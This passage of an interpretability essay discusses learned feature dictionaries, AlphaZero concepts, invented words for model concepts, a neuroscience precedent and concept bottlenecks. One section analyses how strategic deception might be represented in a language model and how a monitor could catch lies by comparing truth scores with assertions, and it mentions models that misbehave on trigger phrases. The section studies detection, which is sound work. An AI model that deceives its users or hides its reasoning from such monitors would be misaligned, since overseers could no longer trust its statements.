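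This result is now dated, and it doesn't show that human lists are better in general. It covers one task in one small model, and Makelov and colleagues did not tune their autoencoders exhaustively. They also took the three attributes from earlier work that had reverse-engineered how GPT-2 Small does the task, so their list wasn't really a priori. They acknowledge that a different set of attributes might describe the model equally well.

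In the comparisons described earlier, the mean difference beat autoencoder features on *AXBENCH*, but autoencoder features usually steered more strongly than the concept direction for moral foundations. This may be because the moral study used the ten features most associated with each foundation, while *AXBENCH* used single features. A researcher can't assume that either source of directions will be better for her concepts.

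### Why a learned dictionary is not ground truth

It is tempting to treat a learned dictionary as the complete list and count how many of its features the ontology includes. However, the dictionary has gaps of its own, partly because of how researchers train it. A typical autoencoder minimises the error in its reconstruction plus a penalty λ times the total activity of its features. If a concept has strength a in an activation and doesn't overlap with other features, representing it at the best possible activity lowers this total by

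(a − λ/2)²

when a is greater than λ/2. With λ = 1, a concept of strength 1 lowers the total by 0.25, and one of strength 0.8 lowers it by only 0.09. Training can therefore turn a modest difference in strength into a much larger difference in how much a concept is worth representing.

This may help explain what Makelov and colleagues call occlusion. In one attention head, the indirect object and the repeated name affected the output about equally, but the vectors for the repeated name were slightly shorter. The autoencoders found features for many individual indirect objects but few repeated names. When the researchers weakened the indirect objects, the autoencoders found features for more of the repeated names. A dictionary can therefore lack a concept that affects the model's output.

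The opposite fault is over-splitting. The order of the names has only two possible values, but the autoencoders often divided it among ten or more features, each of which responded to a small group of sentences with no obvious common meaning. Counting each one as a missing concept would greatly exaggerate the ontology's gaps.

The labels on features need testing too. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, explain that a second language model usually writes each label after reading texts on which the feature is active. The label is a guess about what the feature detects, and is not based on evidence of what the feature does. When they tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with public autoencoders for Llama 3.1, they could extract features and steer with them, but success depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context. They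 also had difficulty distinguishing features on similar themes.

Researchers also have no agreed way to know when a dictionary is complete. Ronge and colleagues note that Anthropic considered its dictionary of about 34 million features orders of magnitude too small, without defining what a complete set would be.

Learned features are more useful as suggestions for missing concepts. The researcher can subtract her list's reconstruction ĥ from h, find the inputs where the remainder affects the output most, and look for learned features that are active on those inputs. She then writes a definition for each candidate and tests it the same way as her own concepts.

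### Concepts that people lack

A concept that people don't have may be hard to define. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted such concepts from AlphaZero, the chess program that learned by playing against itself.

Before a move, AlphaZero compares many possible continuations. The researchers took the continuation it preferred and several inferior ones, and looked for a vector with few non-zero numbers that scored higher at every step in the preferred continuation than in the inferior ones. Sometimes they looked for a lower score instead, since a plan can also aim to avoid something. When they tested the method on concepts people already had, the scores had the required order in 95% to 99% of new examples for the presence of particular pieces, and in 73% to 77% for concepts from the chess program Stockfish.

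They then narrowed down the candidates in three ways:

- **Difficulty:** they used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.
- **Teachability:** they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, and checked whether it chose the stronger version's moves in new positions of the same kind. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
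- **Novelty:** they kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector better from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on games between strong human players. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would also pass the novelty filter.

The teachability test had a good control, which trained the weaker version on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This improved its performance on a concept's positions much less than training on that concept's positions did. Training on the concept's positions also helped it on random ones, but less, so what it learned was partly general and partly specific to the concept.

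Finally, Schut and colleagues showed example positions to four top grandmasters, who then found AlphaZero's moves more often. In one position, most players would capture a pawn on the side of the board where the fighting is, while AlphaZero withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side. The improvement suggests that experts can learn such ideas, but the study only compared four players before and after, so some of the improvement could come from practice with unusual puzzles.

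The new concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in ways that break the usual human principles, so they may be less alien than "concepts that people lack" implies. It is also unclear how well the method would work for language models, because most conversations have no equivalent of a winning position.

In *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, Schut (2025) describes a general process in which researchers locate a concept, verify that it influences the model's behaviour, and only then translate it into a form people understand. With a human-made ontology, people name the concepts before researchers look for them in the model.

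### New words for a model's concepts

Hewitt and colleagues propose giving such concepts new words, as chess players did with "fork" and "pin". They argue that a system that surpasses people will probably have more concepts that we lack, in reply to the objection that models will come to share our concepts as they improve. They also argue that a long description in existing words is not enough, because short words are easier to combine, as "house" is in "houseboat", and nobody would want to explain what a house is each time.

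A follow-up allows a partial test of the second objection. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added invented words to Gemma 3 4B. For each word, they trained only the vector that represents it in the input, using requests such as "Give me a ___ answer" followed by answers of the desired kind. They covered seven simple concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers.

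They then asked the model what each new word meant, replaced the word in the request with the model's explanation, and measured how far this moved the answers from normal toward the training examples. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap, the model's long explanations 83%, and its best one-word synonyms 39%. For these concepts, existing words worked nearly as well as a new one if there were enough of them. This is not very surprising, because people had chosen all seven concepts and could already describe them.

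Gemma produced an unexpected synonym, "lack", for the word that meant single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median length of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, since people wouldn't normally use it to mean "brief". Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so the word may not have the same effect on other models.

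The wording of an ontology entry can itself be wrong, because a model may respond to a word in a way that the word's definition doesn't predict. The experiment shows that an input vector can be found that makes Gemma give short answers, and that the English word "lack" has a similar effect. It doesn't show that Gemma already had a direction for brevity associated with "lack".

### Human concepts without a single counterpart

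An ontology can also contain a concept that is useful for describing a model's behaviour but has no direction of its own. The post *a problem to solve before building a deception detector* argues that strategic deception could be one. It contrasts intentional descriptions, which mention beliefs and goals, with algorithmic ones, which explain how the computation works. Refusal seems to have a fairly simple counterpart, since one direction can make a model refuse. For deception, the post considers several other possibilities:

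- The model may combine simpler states, such as what it takes to be true and what it expects the user to believe.
- It may use different mechanisms for different wordings or situations.
- The behaviour may emerge from so many interactions that no compact description of the mechanism exists.

Searching for a deception direction could be a mistake like that of the visitor imagined by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who sees a university's colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is.

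The first possibility is easy to illustrate. Let t be 1 if the model takes a statement to be true and −1 if it takes it to be false, and let a be 1 if it asserts the statement and −1 if it denies it. The model is lying when t and a differ:

| t | a | Lying? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No |
| −1 | −1 | No |
| 1 | −1 | Yes |
| −1 | 1 | Yes |

If the four cases are equally common, the average of (t, a) is (0, 0) for both lies and honest statements, so the mean difference is zero. No linear probe on these two numbers can get more than three of the four cases right. But reading both t and a is enough to detect every lie, by checking whether they differ. A later layer may or may not calculate this and store the result in a direction.

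This is a good reply to the claim that researchers must find deception itself before building a detector. A monitor that compared a reliable truth score with the model's assertions would catch lies without a separate entry for lying. However, lying isn't always strategic. A model trained to always call the sky green would output a falsehood, but not because it predicts that the user will believe it. A model that misbehaves whenever a trigger phrase appears may also be reacting to the phrase without any plan. To call either behavior strategic, a researcher would need evidence that it depends on the model's predictions of what people will think and do.

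Friedman and Duede consider attempts to map internal states onto everyday psychological categories too fragile to answer questions about strategic deception. I think that goes too far for its components, such as "takes this to be false" and "expects the user to believe this", because a researcher can test them separately. The ontology should list these components and define strategic deception as a pattern across them. If a single deception direction still improves predictions in new situations after the researcher accounts for the components, it should have its own entry.

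### The precedent from neuroscience

Neuroscientists faced the same problem when brain scanners let them look for the functions that psychologists had named, such as memory, attention and fear. They recorded which regions became more active during a task that was supposed to involve each function. Many regions were active in many different tasks, so activity in a region was not enough to identify the function involved.

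Russell Poldrack measured this problem in 2006 for Broca's area, which neuroscientists had long associated with language. In a database of published experiments, the area was active in about 19.1% of comparisons that involved language and about 8.5% of those that didn't. If the two kinds are equally likely beforehand, activity in Broca's area raises the probability that language is involved from 50% to only

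0.191 / (0.191 + 0.085) ≈ 69%

Likewise, a direction that responds strongly to anger is poor evidence of anger if it responds to many other things.

Emotions were particularly hard to map. Kristen Lindquist and colleagues combined the results of many imaging studies in 2012 and found little evidence that emotions such as fear and disgust each have their own brain region. Other researchers have since distinguished emotions by patterns of activity across many regions. The earlier failure was therefore partly due to looking for single regions, and looking for a single direction in an AI model risks the same failure.

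To revise the categories, the neuroscientists Cathy Price and Karl Friston proposed in 2005 that a brain region's label should be general enough to cover all the tasks that activate it. This can make a label accurate but uninformative, since "integrates information" would fit much of the brain. Poldrack instead proposed treating the list of mental functions as a formal ontology that brain data can help to correct. He and his colleagues started the Cognitive Atlas, a public database of mental functions, the tasks meant to measure them, and how they are related.

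Cognitive control is the set of abilities that let people override habits and change plans. In 2010, Agatha Lenartowicz, Poldrack and others tested whether a classifier could use brain activity to tell its supposed components apart. It could for some components, but "task switching" was hard to distinguish from the rest. This made task switching a candidate for revision, though the failure could also have come from the tasks or the coarse measurements.

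The precedent supports starting from a human list and expecting to change it. Researchers who study language models have a large advantage in revising such a list over those who rely on brain scans, because they can record every activation exactly and repeat an experiment with one direction altered. Brain scans average over very large numbers of neurons and cannot by themselves show what a region causes.

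### Training a model to use the list

An alternative to revising the list is to train the model to use it. A concept bottleneck does this by forcing all information through units that stand for listed concepts. Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, inserted such a layer into a small model that turns sentences into vectors of 384 numbers. The layer replaced each activation with its reconstruction from 100 concepts. An algorithm had selected the concepts from Wikipedia's categories, favouring subcategories whose scores varied more across texts than their parent category's.

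On three classification tasks, the modified models agreed with the original 93% to 99% of the time. But Bidusa and Markovitch had first retrained the later layers to make up for the lost information, so these figures don't measure how much of the original behaviour the 100 concepts recovered. Any 100 directions in a 384-dimensional space keep a good deal of information, so the most useful comparison would be with 100 random directions and the same retraining.

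Retraining also allows leakage, in which a unit carries information beyond what its label covers. Suppose a bottleneck in the email model has only two units, anger and topic, but the model must also send Spanish emails to a Spanish-speaking clerk. Training might set the anger unit to 0.90 for angry English emails and 0.91 for angry Spanish ones, with a similar gap for calm emails. Anyone who reads the unit as "angry if above 0.5" will find it perfectly accurate, while later layers use the second decimal place to identify the language. To detect this, a researcher can replace each score with the average for emails with the same label and see whether the model's answers change. If they do, the model was using more than the label.

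In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) reserved 16 of the 3,072 numbers in Phi-3-Mini's activations for five concepts (dogs, cats, animals, food and programming) and left the rest of the model free. They inserted the correct values themselves during the first stage of training, then stopped and trained the model to produce the values on its own. Nothing required the model to use these values when writing.

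Even so, the model came to depend on them. When the researchers switched on "animals" and "dogs" and asked for a funny story, the model wrote about a dog. When they switched "dogs" off and left "animals" on, it wrote about an owl and a squirrel. With "animals", "dogs" and "programming" all on, it wrote about a dog that learned to code. These individual examples show that control is possible, but not how often it works.

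The model still recorded the concepts outside the reserved numbers. At one layer, probes that excluded those numbers were 71.9% accurate on average and 93.2% accurate for programming. Before training, probes on the whole activation averaged 82.3%. Accuracy on finance, which had no reserved numbers, fell by only 1.6 points, so most of the drop was specific to the listed concepts. Ye and Cui interpret the drop as the model gradually abandoning redundant copies. But enough remained that switching off a labelled unit might not remove the concept, particularly if further training encouraged the model to use the other copy.

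Training on a list makes sense for someone who wants reliable controls and is willing to change the model. It can't validate an ontology of the original model, because the training creates the match that the researcher wanted to test. It also made the model worse at predicting text. Perplexity (lower is better) rose from 11.04 to 11.16 with 16 reserved numbers and to 12.22 with 128. At 16 numbers for every five concepts, a list of 171 emotions would need about 550.
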